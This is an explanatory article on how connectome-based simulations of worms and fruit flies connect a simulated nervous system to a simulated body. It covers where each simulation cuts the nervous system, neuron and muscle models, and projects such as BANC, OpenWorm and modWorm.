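# How connectome-based simulations of worms and flies handle the boundary between nervous system and body

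## What an embodied simulation consists of

An embodied simulation couples a model of an animal's nervous system to a model of its body and runs the two together in a simulated world. Some of these simulations start from a *connectome*, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Most of those model the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* or the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*.

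Every connectome ends somewhere in the animal. Images of a fly's brain stop at the neck, and images that include the rest of its central nervous system stop where the nerves leave for the legs and wings. Anyone simulating a connectome must decide what to put beyond that edge, because the neurons there need input and the network's output has to move something. The *cut* is where a simulation stops modelling the animal's own nervous tissue or body and substitutes something simpler. The *interface* is the set of rules or trained networks that turn simulated physical events into neural input and neural output into movement.

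An adult hermaphrodite worm has 302 neurons, joined by 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells) in the dataset behind *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*. A fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain and 20,000 in its *ventral nerve cord*, which lies in the thorax, serves the legs, wings and abdomen, and is comparable to the vertebrate spinal cord. The fly figures come from *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026), which maps both parts in one adult female. Its dataset is called BANC, for Brain And Nerve Cord, and a second dataset, MaleCNS, covers the same parts in a male. *Descending neurons* run through the fly's neck from brain to cord, and *ascending neurons* run the other way.

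### Once round the loop

The parts of the simulated fly in *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) are arranged in the order a signal travels through them. Suppose something pushes on the fly's leg and bends a joint.

In the animal, a sense organ inside the leg detects the joint's new angle. *Sensory neurons*, also called afferents, carry signals from sense organs and the body's interior into the central nervous system. *Proprioception* is the sensing of the position, movement and load of one's own body parts. A simulation usually replaces the sense organ with a rule that converts the simulated leg's joint angle into a firing rate for the appropriate sensory neurons.

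The signal then enters the central network as spikes, the brief all-or-nothing pulses that neurons send. Some of it stays in the nerve cord, and some may go up to the brain and back down. Part of it reaches *motor neurons*, whose spikes make a muscle contract. The simulation replaces the muscle with an *actuator*, a muscle model or motor that produces force at a joint. The force acts on the *body model*, a simulated body with shape, mass, joints or soft tissue, and contact forces. The leg moves against the push, which changes the joint angle and therefore how the sensory neurons fire.

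The vertebrate loop has the same parts in the same order. In *Embodied sensorimotor control*, Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) describe how signals about touch and limb position travel up the spinal cord to the cortex. They note that every signal to a muscle leaves through pools of motor neurons in the cord.

In a *closed loop*, movement changes the sensory input, which then changes the movement. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) distinguishes two such loops, one between nervous system and body and one between body and environment. A simulation can close one and leave the other open. In Muñoz Arias's fly simulation, walking changes the odour at the antennae, but the nerve cord receives no proprioception from the legs. The walking comes from a *stand-in controller*, an engineered or trained controller that does work the animal's own circuits would do.

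### What a connectome records and what it leaves out

A connectome records which neurons connect to each other and by how many synapses. Fly connectomes also include a predicted transmitter for each neuron, which modellers use to decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits its targets. Software extracts most of this data from electron microscope images, and people then correct the traced cells. For BANC, that correction took 155 proofreaders about 38.6 person-years.

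Bates and colleagues report that 87% of the synapses their software detects in BANC are real and that it finds 78% of the real ones. Only 18% of the detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides, mostly because just 23% of the receiving ends have been matched to an identified cell so far. A simulation of BANC therefore runs on a sample of that fly's synapses.

The largest omission from a connectome is the strength of connections. The map may show forty synapses between two neurons, but it does not give the effect of one spike across them, so modellers use the synapse count as a proxy. The proxy is rough, because counts can differ widely between maps of the same species. Muñoz Arias counted 41.8 million synapses in BANC and 124 million in MaleCNS, although the two have similar numbers of neurons. Much of that threefold difference presumably comes from how the synapses were detected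 rather than from the flies themselves. To keep both networks responding selectively to sugar, Muñoz Arias had to make each MaleCNS synapse about a third weaker than each BANC synapse.

The sign of a connection, meaning whether it excites or inhibits its target, is also uncertain. According to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, electrical recordings have not established which of the worm's chemical synapses excite and which inhibit, and researchers commonly assume that 26 neurons are the inhibitory ones. In the fly, the transmitter prediction is sometimes wrong for important cells. For example, the APL neuron inhibits the Kenyon cells, which encode odours, but the BANC prediction implies that it excites them.

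The fly maps omit almost all electrical synapses, also called gap junctions, because the images do not reveal them. The worm's connectome includes them. The fly's escape jump shows how this omission can affect a simulation. The jump depends on a connection from the giant fibre, a large descending neuron, to the motor neuron of the jump muscle. BANC shows 13 chemical synapses on that connection, counting both sides of the body, but Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) found in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that these do not carry the signal in simulation. In the living fly, gap junctions also couple the two cells. When the team kept the chemical synapses and manually added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses per side, the motor neuron began to follow the giant fibre.

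A wiring diagram does not contain neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how neurons respond and often acts outside synapses. Worm researchers have had to map it from other evidence. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* built its network of monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin, from published data on which cells express which genes. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* compares the peptide signalling network with the synaptic and gap-junction networks. A connectome also does not record internal state, such as whether a fly was hungry or sated, which affects how it responds to sugar.

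### The neuron model behind most of the fly simulations

To run a map, a builder needs a rule for what each neuron does with its input. Nearly all the fly models take theirs from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It is a *leaky integrate-and-fire model*: each neuron sums its inputs, loses charge over time and spikes at a threshold. Two quantities describe a neuron, its voltage $v$ and a synaptic input $g$:

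$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = (v_0 - v) + g, \qquad \tau_s \frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

In the first equation, the voltage $v$ moves toward $v_0 + g$, and in the second, the input $g$ decays. When $v$ passes the threshold, the neuron spikes, $v$ returns to rest and $g$ to zero, and the neuron does not respond to input for a short refractory period. After a delay, the spike raises $g$ in every target neuron if the sender is excitatory, or lowers it if the sender is inhibitory, by the number of synapses times a fixed weight.

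| Quantity | Published value |
|---|---|
| Resting and reset voltage, $v_0$ | −52 mV |
| Spike threshold | −45 mV |
| Membrane time constant, $\tau_m$ | 20 ms |
| Synaptic time constant, $\tau_s$ | 5 ms |
| Delay from spike to effect | 1.8 ms |
| Refractory period | 2.2 ms |
| Weight per synapse | 0.275 mV |

All but the last value come from earlier fly models and recordings. Shiu and colleagues chose the weight so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, fire at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. Changing the weight by 30% had little effect on the model's accuracy. The default model agreed with experiment on 91% of 164 predictions, compared with 88% for the higher weight and 85% for the lower one, with the sensory drive adjusted to compensate.

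How much input does it take to make one of these neurons fire? Start it at rest and let a single volley arrive, so that $g$ jumps at once to some value $G$. With the time constants above, the voltage rises over rest by

$$v(t) - v_0 = \frac{G}{3}\left(e^{-t/20} - e^{-t/5}\right)$$

with $t$ in milliseconds. This peaks after 9.2 ms at 0.157 $G$. The input fades four times faster than the membrane can respond, so most of the jump never shows up in the voltage. Threshold lies 7 mV above rest, so $G$ must reach 7 / 0.157, or about 44.5 mV, and at 0.275 mV each that takes 162 synapses. Minnick and colleagues give the same figure, roughly 160. A single synapse moves the voltage by 0.043 mV at most.

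That figure is for a single volley from rest, but repeated input adds up. The average of $g$ equals the weight times $\tau_s$ times the number of synaptic events per second, so about 51 synapses will hold the voltage near threshold if their presynaptic neurons each fire 100 times a second. Weak pathways can therefore still conduct if upstream neurons fire fast enough.

In the model, every neuron stays at −52 mV and the whole network is silent until something drives it. Real nervous systems have *background activity*, firing that continues without any particular stimulus. The model lacks this activity, which matters because inhibition has no effect on a neuron that is already silent. Shiu and colleagues encountered this problem with a cell type called Phantom. Activating Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, and they suggest that it does so by inhibiting a second inhibitory neuron,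 which stops it from suppressing the feeding pathway. In the model, the second neuron never fires, so activating Phantom has no effect.

Minnick and colleagues found that a model using the BANC fly connectome without adjustment may be silent before it receives input but does not always fall silent again afterward. Weak input to its smell receptors left two thirds of its Kenyon cells firing after the input stopped. The cause is a loop of excitatory connections in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell. The model probably makes these connections too strong.

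In these models, the interface activates the network by adding 68.75 mV to a chosen neuron's voltage at each input event. This is almost ten times what the neuron needs to spike, so practically every event produces a spike. The simulated sensory neuron therefore repeats the spike train that the interface supplies and does no sensing itself.

Because the model neurons are so crude, researchers usually test whether the wiring matters by running a *rewired control*, a copy of the network with its connections shuffled. Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights across the brain and stimulated the sugar neurons again. MN9 fired in every run with the real weights and in 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones.

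### Simulated bodies and trained controllers

The body side of the loop usually runs in a physics engine, a program that computes how objects move under forces. The fly models mostly use MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, which DeepMind acquired in 2021 and released as open source in 2022, according to MuJoCo's *Overview*. At each moment the engine solves the equation of motion in MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the same documentation:

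$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

In this equation $v$ stands for the velocities of the joints, not for a voltage. $M$ describes how mass is distributed over the body in its current pose, and $c$ combines gravity and the forces that arise from rotation. $\tau$ is the forces from actuators, springs and surrounding fluid, and $J^{T} f$ is the forces from contacts and joint limits. Contact forces are the hardest to compute, so MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft, which makes finding the forces an optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly and reliably. The engine then uses the forces to compute the accelerations, advances the body by a small time step and repeats the process. A simulated fly needs steps of around 0.1 ms, because its wings beat about 200 times a second.

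Each actuator in MuJoCo takes one control number and produces one force. The force may also depend on the joint's current position and speed, so an actuator can behave like a plain motor or a servo that pulls the joint toward a target angle. Servos are convenient, and Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) used them for every joint of their fly except those of the wings in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*. Because muscles are neither pure servos nor pure motors, they advise interpreting only the resulting torques biologically, not the control signals.

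A physics engine computes how a body moves under given forces, but something else has to supply the forces that make it walk. If the simulated nervous system does not, the builder needs a stand-in controller, which can be trained. In reinforcement learning, an artificial neural network receives the body's simulated sensory signals and sends commands to its actuators. A scoring rule assigns a reward at every step, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights over very many attempts to increase the total reward. Rewarding speed alone can produce gaits that no animal uses. Imitation learning avoids this by training on recordings of real behaviour. The two methods are often combined by basing the reward on how closely the simulated body matches the recorded one. In *MIMIC-MJX*, a system that has trained controllers for rat, fly and worm bodies, the reward combines the position and orientation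 of the whole body with the joint angles and the positions of the limb tips.

Vaxenburg and colleagues trained their walking controller this way on about 64 minutes of video-tracked fly walking, over roughly a billion simulation steps. The trained network takes a steering command, the desired change in the body's position and heading, and computes how each leg should move. It replaces the nerve cord but does not model it. Its information about how flies walk came from the recordings, so a connectome simulation attached upstream would only have to supply the steering command, six numbers per time step.

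## Choosing where to cut and counting what each cut severs

The neck is a convenient place to end the simulated connectome when a fly's walking controller takes only a steering command, because the brain sends steering signals through the neck to the nerve cord. Many other signals also pass through the neck, in both directions, so modelers need a list of the cells that cross each possible boundary before they choose where to cut. They can make this list for the fly using the BANC connectome, which includes an intact neck and the stumps of the nerves that serve the body.

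### Linking neurons to body parts

BANC contains no legs or leg muscles because Bates and colleagues removed the fly's legs and proboscis before dissecting out the brain and nerve cord. They therefore had to infer what each severed axon had connected to. They first marked every axon in 47 image planes that cut across the nerves and traced each one inward. They used two more planes through the neck to identify the descending and ascending neurons.

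To work out which muscle a leg or wing motor neuron served, the team compared it with published descriptions. They looked at the nerve its axon leaves by, the position of its cell body, the course of its main branch and the shape of its dendrites (the branches that receive input). For sensory neurons, they used earlier studies of each sense organ and matches to older connectomes.

Some output neurons do not drive muscles. Endocrine cells release hormones, and other neurons act on the gut, the reproductive tract or other internal organs. The team distinguished these from motor neurons by consulting the literature and looking for large dense-core vesicles, which typically hold peptides. The term *effector neuron* covers all these output cells, including motor neurons.

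The team gave 99.4% of effector neurons one of 24 body-part labels, and 99.8% of sensory neurons one of 45. But the labels are less precise than those percentages suggest. One is just "abdomen", and most neurons in the abdominal nerves have unknown targets or sense organs. The team could not tell whether some abdominal output neurons drive muscle or something else. They identified a few neurons, such as the leg's presumed pain sensors, by their resemblance to neurons in the larva.

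### Counting the severed neurons

Sorting the BANC counts by the boundary each group crosses gives the following totals.

| Group | Neurons | Crosses the neck | Crosses the body's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending | 1,316 | yes | no |
| Ascending | 1,849 | yes | no |
| Sensory ascending (from a body nerve up to the brain) | 517 | yes | yes |
| Sensory descending (from a head nerve down to the cord) | 13 | yes | yes |
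| Ascending neurons that exit through another nerve | 5 | yes | yes |
| All other sensory | 15,610 | no | yes |
| Motor | 805 | no | yes |
| Other endocrine and visceral | 221 | no | yes |
| **Total** | | **3,700** | **17,171** |

The exact totals can differ from fly to fly. For example, one pair of neurons ascends to the brain in BANC but stays within the nerve cord in two other mapped flies.

Cutting at the neck severs about a fifth as many neurons as cutting at the body's edge, and the entire reduction is in inputs. A brain model cut at the neck receives input from 2,366 neurons from below, compared with 16,140 sensory neurons at the edge. The neck has more output neurons, with 1,316 descending neurons compared with 1,031 effector neurons at the edge. Bates and colleagues use this comparison to argue against the idea that the brain sends the cord a small set of simple commands.

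A brain model cut at the neck also has a boundary at the head's own nerves. The brain contains the motor neurons of the eyes, antennae, mouthparts and foregut, and the cord contains those of the legs, wings, abdomen and hindgut. According to Bates and colleagues, sensory neurons make up 33% of the cord's neurons and effector neurons 3.4%, or about 8,100 and 840 of roughly 24,600. The remaining sensory and effector neurons, about 8,000 and 190, are on the head's side. Adding these to the 3,700 neurons that cross the neck gives the brain model a full boundary of about 11,900 neurons, about 70% of the boundary of the whole nervous system. A builder can leave many of these inputs silent, but that is also a decision about the interface.

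### What the severed neurons carry

The number of neurons a cut severs is a poor measure of its difficulty if nobody knows what those neurons do. Only about 300 (9.3%) of the 3,165 ascending and descending neurons have a known function. Bates and colleagues sorted all 3,165 into 17 clusters by their connections and hypothesized a role for each cluster, such as walking, grooming or threat response. Many clusters, however, contain neurons with quite different partners.

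A cut at the neck also interrupts signals about midway through their processing. The shortest route from a sensory neuron to an ascending or descending neuron typically takes three synaptic steps, and the route from there to an effector neuron typically takes three more.

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the neck as a bottleneck whose neurons integrate signals as well as relay them. Ascending neurons, for example, receive more input from the nerve cord's internal neurons than directly from sensory neurons. The team also estimated how much signal could flow through the network from each sense to each group of muscles. The neck neurons tended to be specific to one sense or to one group of muscles, but not to both, which makes it hard to label a descending neuron with either a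 stimulus or a movement.

A cut at the neck also splits individual neurons. Many descending and many ascending neurons have output synapses in both the brain and the cord. A brain-only map keeps an ascending neuron's outputs in the brain but loses most of the inputs that would determine when it fires, so the builder must either invent its activity or leave it silent.

A cut at the body's edge severs many more lines, but a physics engine produces quantities that suit some of them. The bend of a simulated front leg should affect that leg's proprioceptive neurons, and a motor neuron for a wing-steering muscle should affect the wing's angle. The interface must separately specify how fast a sensory neuron fires at a given joint angle, because knowing which organ it serves doesn't determine that. Other neurons at the edge have no obvious counterpart in the usual body models. For example, an insulin-releasing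 cell has nothing to act on in a body made of rigid segments and joints.

### The local loops

Experiments cannot measure the effect of every neuron on every other neuron, so Bates and colleagues estimated it from the wiring. Their measure, *influence*, treats the nervous system as a linear network. It imagines a steady signal $s$ injected into one or more source neurons, with the activity $r$ of all neurons following

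$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + Wr + s$$

Here $\tau$ is a time constant and $W_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ onto neuron $i$, divided by the total number of input synapses on neuron $i$. The activity eventually settles at

$$r_\infty = (I-W)^{-1}s = s + Ws + W^2s + W^3s + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each successive term adds the routes that are one synapse longer. Suppose a touch neuron provides 10% of an interneuron's input, and that interneuron provides 20% of a motor neuron's input. The route contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the touch neuron's influence on the motor neuron, and any other routes add to it. The team ignored connections of fewer than five synapses and rescaled $W$ so that activity could not grow without limit. They then took the logarithm of the result, because influence falls off roughly exponentially with distance through the network.

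By this measure, most groups of effector neurons receive their strongest influence from sensory neurons in the same body part. Across 14 body parts, scores were significantly higher for the 14 same-part pairings than for the 182 pairings of different parts. Motor neurons of the pharynx, for example, receive their strongest influence from the pharynx's own sensory neurons. Moving the pharynx stimulates those same sensory neurons, so the two groups form a loop. Sensors elsewhere feed into the loop more weakly. Those in the crop, where the fly stores food, might limit feeding if the crop fills too quickly.

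Influence measures distance through the network and does not predict activity. It ignores whether connections excite or inhibit, so a strongly inhibitory route can score as high as an excitatory one. It also has no firing threshold, so a five-synapse connection always passes on its share, though on its own it could not make one of Shiu and colleagues' model neurons fire. Bates and colleagues write that the scores are no substitute for experiments. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the neuroscientist Martha Bhattacharya, who was not involved in the work, warns that predictions of function from anatomy may be wrong. Researchers have found mismatches between anatomical and functional connectomes in flies and worms.

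The finding is anatomical, showing that the most direct routes to an effector neuron usually start in the body part it serves, but it is still a reason against cutting at the neck. For the legs, wings and abdomen, these routes lie in the cord, so a brain-only model loses them and needs a stand-in controller to replace them. The loops of the pharynx, proboscis and antennae mostly lie on the brain's side and survive. The harm from cutting at the neck therefore depends on the behaviour, and is much greater for walking than for extending the proboscis.

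The same result could also support the opposite conclusion. If the nervous system consists of tight local modules with weak links between them, the weak links look like a sensible place to cut. Speaking to The Transmitter, Anita Devineni, another neuroscientist outside the project, described the long-range signals as "gentle nudges". A stand-in that handled the local work well might need little more than those nudges from the brain.

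This argument has some force, but the neck does not cleanly divide the nervous system. When Bates and colleagues divided 50,568 central neurons into 13 densely connected networks, many of the networks spanned both brain and cord. Important loops also run through the neck, and a stand-in that only accepts commands breaks them. The descending neuron DNp10 drives landing, apparently by extending the legs. An ascending neuron with input from the leg's sensors is positioned to inhibit DNp10, which could stop the extension once the feet touch a surface. Another ascending neuron seems to carry flight-steering signals back to the brain region that tracks the fly's heading. A third relays signals from what are probably oxygen sensors in the abdomen to the brain's insulin-releasing cells.

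### What each map allows

The choice of map limits where a simulation can cut. FlyWire, the map behind most brain-only fly models, contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses from one female brain, according to *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic of the Drosophila Early Olfactory System* (2026). A simulation that uses FlyWire alone has to cut at the neck or nearer the head. Joining FlyWire to a separate map of a nerve cord requires matching the two halves of each neck neuron across different flies. *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons* addresses this problem, but Bates and colleagues note that such work had reconstructed only a minority of the neck neurons.

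BANC solves this problem but introduces others. It lacks the lamina (the first relay behind the compound eye) and the ocelli (three simple eyes on top of the head). About 9,390 cells are missing, including the R1–R6 photoreceptors, which are six of the eight in each facet of the compound eye. Several other cell types that reach into the lamina are incomplete. A BANC simulation that includes vision must therefore feed in most visual signals downstream of the photoreceptors, even if the rest of the model is cut at the sense organs. The images behind FlyWire include both the lamina and the ocelli. The BANC dissection also damaged both antennal nerves, which affects the neurons that detect sound and wind.

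BANC is also less complete at the level of synapses, with identified cells on both sides of 18% of them, compared with 41.9% in the FlyWire brain and 40.1% in the male connectome.

This difference explains most of the threefold gap between the synapse counts that Muñoz Arias took from the two whole-nervous-system maps. The software detected about 218 million synaptic links in BANC's standard release, and 18% of that is 39 million. The male preprint reports 312 million, and 40.1% of that is 125 million. Differences in detection account for a factor of about 1.4, and differences in cell identification for about 2.2. Further proofreading should therefore narrow the gap, and simulations tuned to the current version of BANC may need retuning.

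The male map, MaleCNS, is the obvious alternative. Berg and colleagues' final paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, appeared in *Cell* in September 2026. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) reports that the released version has 166,700 neurons, of which 217 have no synaptic connections. Accounts differ on which parts of the visual system are missing, so anyone planning to simulate vision would need to check the data directly. Bates and colleagues list the lamina and ocellar ganglion as missing from the male map too, while the 2025 preprint by Berg and colleagues mentions only that some R1–R6 photoreceptors could not be reconstructed.

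With two complete maps, a builder can test whether a result holds in more than one animal, as Muñoz Arias did. According to the preprint, the sensory and motor periphery is largely the same in both sexes, so most of an interface should carry over. The abdomen is the main exception. Bates and colleagues estimate that the female cord has up to 83 effector neurons that differ in shape from their male counterparts and about 29 with no male counterpart. Together these make up around 13% of the cord's effector neurons. BANC appears to be the only available map that includes the complete abdominal part of the female cord.

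Worms are easier to start modeling than flies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists ten complete *C. elegans* connectomes, covering both sexes and five developmental stages. Worm maps also record which motor neurons connect to which muscles, so a model can follow the real wiring to a muscle cell. In the fly connectome BANC, the motor axons end where the nerve was cut, so modelers have to use other studies to identify the muscles they connect to.

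### Four places to cut

A model can extend only as far as its connectome map, but a project may cut it off earlier. Muñoz Arias's simulation includes the nerve cord and its motor neurons. For walking, however, it takes the signal from a few descending neurons and does not use the leg motor neurons. The cut for walking is therefore at the neck, while the cut for leg reflexes is at the motor neurons.

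Muñoz Arias also describes a company demonstration that connected a brain-only connectome to NeuroMechFly, a physics-based model of the fly's body, through a few hand-picked descending neurons. OpenWorm, an open-science project to simulate *C. elegans*, is at the far end of the range and models the worm's muscles as well as its neurons.

| Cut | What the model keeps | What the builder must supply | Projects |
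|---|---|---|---|
| Brain with no body | The brain | Input to chosen neurons, and a way to read the output | Shiu and colleagues |
| Neck | The brain, sometimes with a cord that the movement command bypasses | A stand-in for the cord's control of movement, and a body | The company demonstration with NeuroMechFly; Muñoz Arias, for walking |
| Sensory and motor neurons | The brain and nerve cord | Sense organs, actuators and a body | Minnick and colleagues; Muñoz Arias, for leg reflexes |
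| Muscle | The nervous system and a model of how muscle produces force | Sense organs and the rest of the body | OpenWorm; Muñoz Arias, for the muscles that power flight |

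## Worm simulations: a whole nervous system driving muscles

A simulation of *C. elegans* can include nearly all of the worm's nervous system and place the boundary with the body at the muscles and skin. Because the worm has only 302 neurons, a simulation can model each one in more detail than fly models do. The worm's connectome also includes the connections from neurons to muscles. The body is a soft tube without limbs or joints. It has 95 body-wall muscles in four rows, and the worm crawls by sending waves of contraction alternately along its back and belly.

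Drawing the boundary further inside the nervous system also has a drawback, because some of the worm's motor neurons sense the body as well as moving it. A model that treats them purely as outputs loses part of the worm's proprioception. Harvard Gazette's *Sophisticated worms* (2012) describes the experiment behind this finding. Researchers used microfluidic devices, chips with tiny channels, to bend the middle of a worm's body, and the tail bent in response. When they used a laser to switch off the tail's motor neurons, which had been engineered to be sensitive to light, the tail stayed locked in one position.

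Aravinthan Samuel, one of the researchers, told the Gazette that this proved the whole sensorimotor loop lies within these neurons. The team also recorded calcium signals from the motor circuit and traced the sensing to B-type motor neurons, the class that drives forward crawling. Silencing alone would not have shown which cells sense the bend, because a silenced motor neuron can't move the tail no matter which cell sensed it.

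### OpenWorm's chain from neuron to movement

OpenWorm, a mostly volunteer project launched in 2011, planned from early on to simulate the soft body along with the neurons. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) described a modular engine for this in *OpenWorm*. In a later overview with the same short title, *OpenWorm*, Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) set out the chain of calculations:

1. A program called c302 starts from the voltages of the neurons.
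2. From these it calculates the voltage of each body-wall muscle cell.
3. The muscle's voltage changes the calcium concentration inside the cell.
4. A second program, Sibernetic, converts the calcium into contraction forces and calculates how the body moves.
5. Other software compares the moving outline of the body with videos of real worms.

Sibernetic represents the worm and the surrounding liquid or gel as particles that push and pull on their neighbours. The current version has about 100,000 particles, of which about 40,000 form the elastic body wall. The link between the two programs divides each muscle's calcium concentration by a fixed reference value, caps the result at 1 and uses that number as the muscle's activation.

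Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) describe *c302*, the neural side of the simulation. The user chooses which neurons to include and how detailed to make them. The simplest option is a leaky integrate-and-fire model like the one in the fly simulations, and the most detailed gives each neuron its real shape and a set of ion channels. The user also chooses the type of synapse. Worm synapses mostly transmit continuously, so c302 offers an "analogue" synapse whose effect varies smoothly with the sending neuron's voltage. At any level of detail, all neurons share one set of cell parameters and all muscles share another, so the neurons differ in their connections and, at the highest level, their shapes, but not in their electrical properties.

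To demonstrate c302, the team built a circuit for forward crawling from 39 neurons: two AVB command neurons, 18 B-type motor neurons and 19 inhibitory D-type motor neurons. The model has 96 muscle cells because c302 gives each of the four rows 24 for convenience, but one of them receives no input.

Most of the wiring came from the connectome, but the team replaced some of it with a hypothesised circuit. They gave every connection the same weight and assumed which ones excite and which inhibit. They also had to supply whatever the 39 neurons lacked:

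- A steady current kept the AVB neurons active.
- Timed pulses contracted the head muscles directly, because the model left out the neurons that control them.
- Further pulses drove the first B-type neuron on the back and on the belly. These stood in for a *central pattern generator*, a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input.
- Extra excitatory links between neighbouring B-type neurons stood in for proprioception.

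In a five-second simulation, waves of activity travelled along the muscles from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm. The circuit can evidently pass a rhythm along the body, but here the injected pulses supplied that rhythm. The stand-in for proprioception passed signals from neuron to neuron without involving a body, so the signals did not depend on bending.

The coupled simulation had similar limits in 2018. Sarma and colleagues set the neuron voltages by hand, and signals ran only from c302 to Sibernetic, though they were developing a return path in which forces on the worm's skin would activate sensory neurons. They judged the simulation's level of detail "inadequate for biological research", mainly because it lacked realistic ion channels. Few of the worm's channels have been recorded electrically, so the project must base many of its channel models on related channels in other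 animals.

### The missing sensory loop in 2026

In February 2026, OpenWorm's simulation still had no return path from the body to the nervous system. *DD019* (2026), the project's design document for the worm's response to touch, describes the existing simulation as open-loop, with sensory neurons that receive artificial currents or no input at all. It lists the program that would close the loop as "to be created". Sarma and colleagues had chosen tap withdrawal, in which a worm backs away when someone taps its dish, as a scientific goal in 2018. Eight years later, the circuit for it existed but did not produce the correct behaviour, and an injected sine wave still drove its motor neurons.

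OpenWorm's roadmap, *Design Documents*, is more positive about the forward path from neurons to muscles. It reports that the coupled simulation, with 302 neurons and 95 muscles, runs and produces movement, though 83 stabilisation issues are outstanding. It lists touch and proprioception as "proposed".

The touch proposal gives a good idea of what an interface at the skin involves. Software would first estimate the strain $\varepsilon$ near each touch neuron from the positions of nearby body-wall particles:

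$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{d}\sqrt{\left\langle |x_k - x_k^0|^2 \right\rangle}$$

Here $x_k$ is a particle's current position, $x_k^0$ is its position at the start of the simulation, $d$ is the typical spacing between particles, and the angle brackets mean an average over the nearby particles. After some smoothing, the strain would open a channel in the neuron's membrane and let in a current

$$I = g\,m(\varepsilon)\,h\,(V - E), \qquad m(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\varepsilon - 0.05)/0.015}}$$

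where $g$ is the maximum conductance, $V$ is the neuron's voltage and $E$ is the voltage at which the current would stop. The factor $m$ rises with strain and reaches one half at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The factor $h$ falls over about 100 ms of sustained strain, so the response fades if the pressure continues. To pass the project's test, a worm crawling forward must reverse within a second of the tap, travel back at least one body length and resume forward crawling within ten seconds.

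As drafted, the strain formula would also respond to ordinary crawling. It compares each particle's position with its starting position, so moving the whole worm forward registers as deformation. With 40,000 particles, the spacing $d$ is about 1/34 of the body's length. A strain of 0.05 is then a shift of about 1/700 of the body's length, or 1.5 micrometres in a worm one millimetre long. Crawling that far would half-open the touch channels without anything touching the worm. A working version would need to subtract the worm's forward movement, and probably its normal bending too. Even with a detailed body model, someone has to decide which deformations count as touch before the model can supply a touch signal.

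The plan for proprioception is at the same stage. OpenWorm's *DD023* (2026) proposes giving the 18 B-type motor neurons channels that respond to local bending. This feedback is meant to keep the crawling wavelength steady to within 10%, compared with 15% without it.

### Does the crawling rhythm need the body?

How much a model loses by omitting stretch feedback depends on where the worm's rhythm comes from. *Gait modulation in C. elegans* (Boyle, Berri and Cohen, 2012) presents the classic case for feedback. Its model has simple on/off motor neurons and a body made of a chain of rods with stretch receptors. When part of the body has bent far enough, the receptors switch the neurons and the bend reverses. The surroundings affect how quickly the body bends, and so when the switch happens. This allows one circuit to produce both a slow crawl on a gel and a fast swimming stroke in water.

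However, Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025), who survey earlier worm models in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, report that the model's crawling becomes unstable after slight changes to the neurons' properties or arrangement, such as replacing the on/off units with more realistic neural dynamics.

Later experiments pointed to rhythm generators inside the nervous system. Kim and colleagues cite two papers from 2018, *Excitatory motor neurons are local oscillators for backward locomotion* by Gao and colleagues and *Distributed rhythm generators underlie Caenorhabditis elegans forward locomotion* by Fouad and colleagues. Modellers have also adopted this idea. The review by Wang-Chen and Ramdya lists a 2021 worm model by Olivares and colleagues in which networks of pattern generators drive locomotion.

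The two accounts are compatible, since motor neurons could generate local rhythms while stretch feedback coordinates them along the body and adjusts them to the surroundings. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that pattern generators alone leave many details of movement unexplained. If so, a worm model without feedback might still crawl, but it would adapt less well when something changes how its body moves.

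### modWorm: feedback calculated backwards from muscle

Kim and colleagues' own model, modWorm, includes feedback. It keeps 279 of the 302 neurons, and most of those it omits belong to the pharynx, the muscular tube the worm feeds with. The voltage $V_i$ of each neuron follows

$$C\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -G^c(V_i - E_{cell}) - \sum_j G^g_{ij}(V_i - V_j) - \sum_j G^s_{ij}\,s_j\,(V_i - E_j) + I_i^{ext}$$

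The terms on the right are the leak through the membrane, the current through gap junctions, the current through chemical synapses and any current injected from outside. $C$ is the cell's capacitance, and each $G$ is a conductance, which for gap junctions and synapses depends on the number of connections in the connectome. The variable $s_j$ describes how strongly neuron $j$ is transmitting and has its own equation. Unlike the fly model, this one has no spike threshold, so signals are graded.

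The simulation uses a published map of nerve–muscle connections to convert the motor neurons' voltages into input to 95 muscles. A model of calcium inside the muscles then turns this input into force. The force moves a two-dimensional body made of rigid segments with springs and dampers at the joints, surrounded by a simulated fluid. The team chose this body over a particle-based one because it needs less computing and stays stable when the neural input changes. It runs in about real time.

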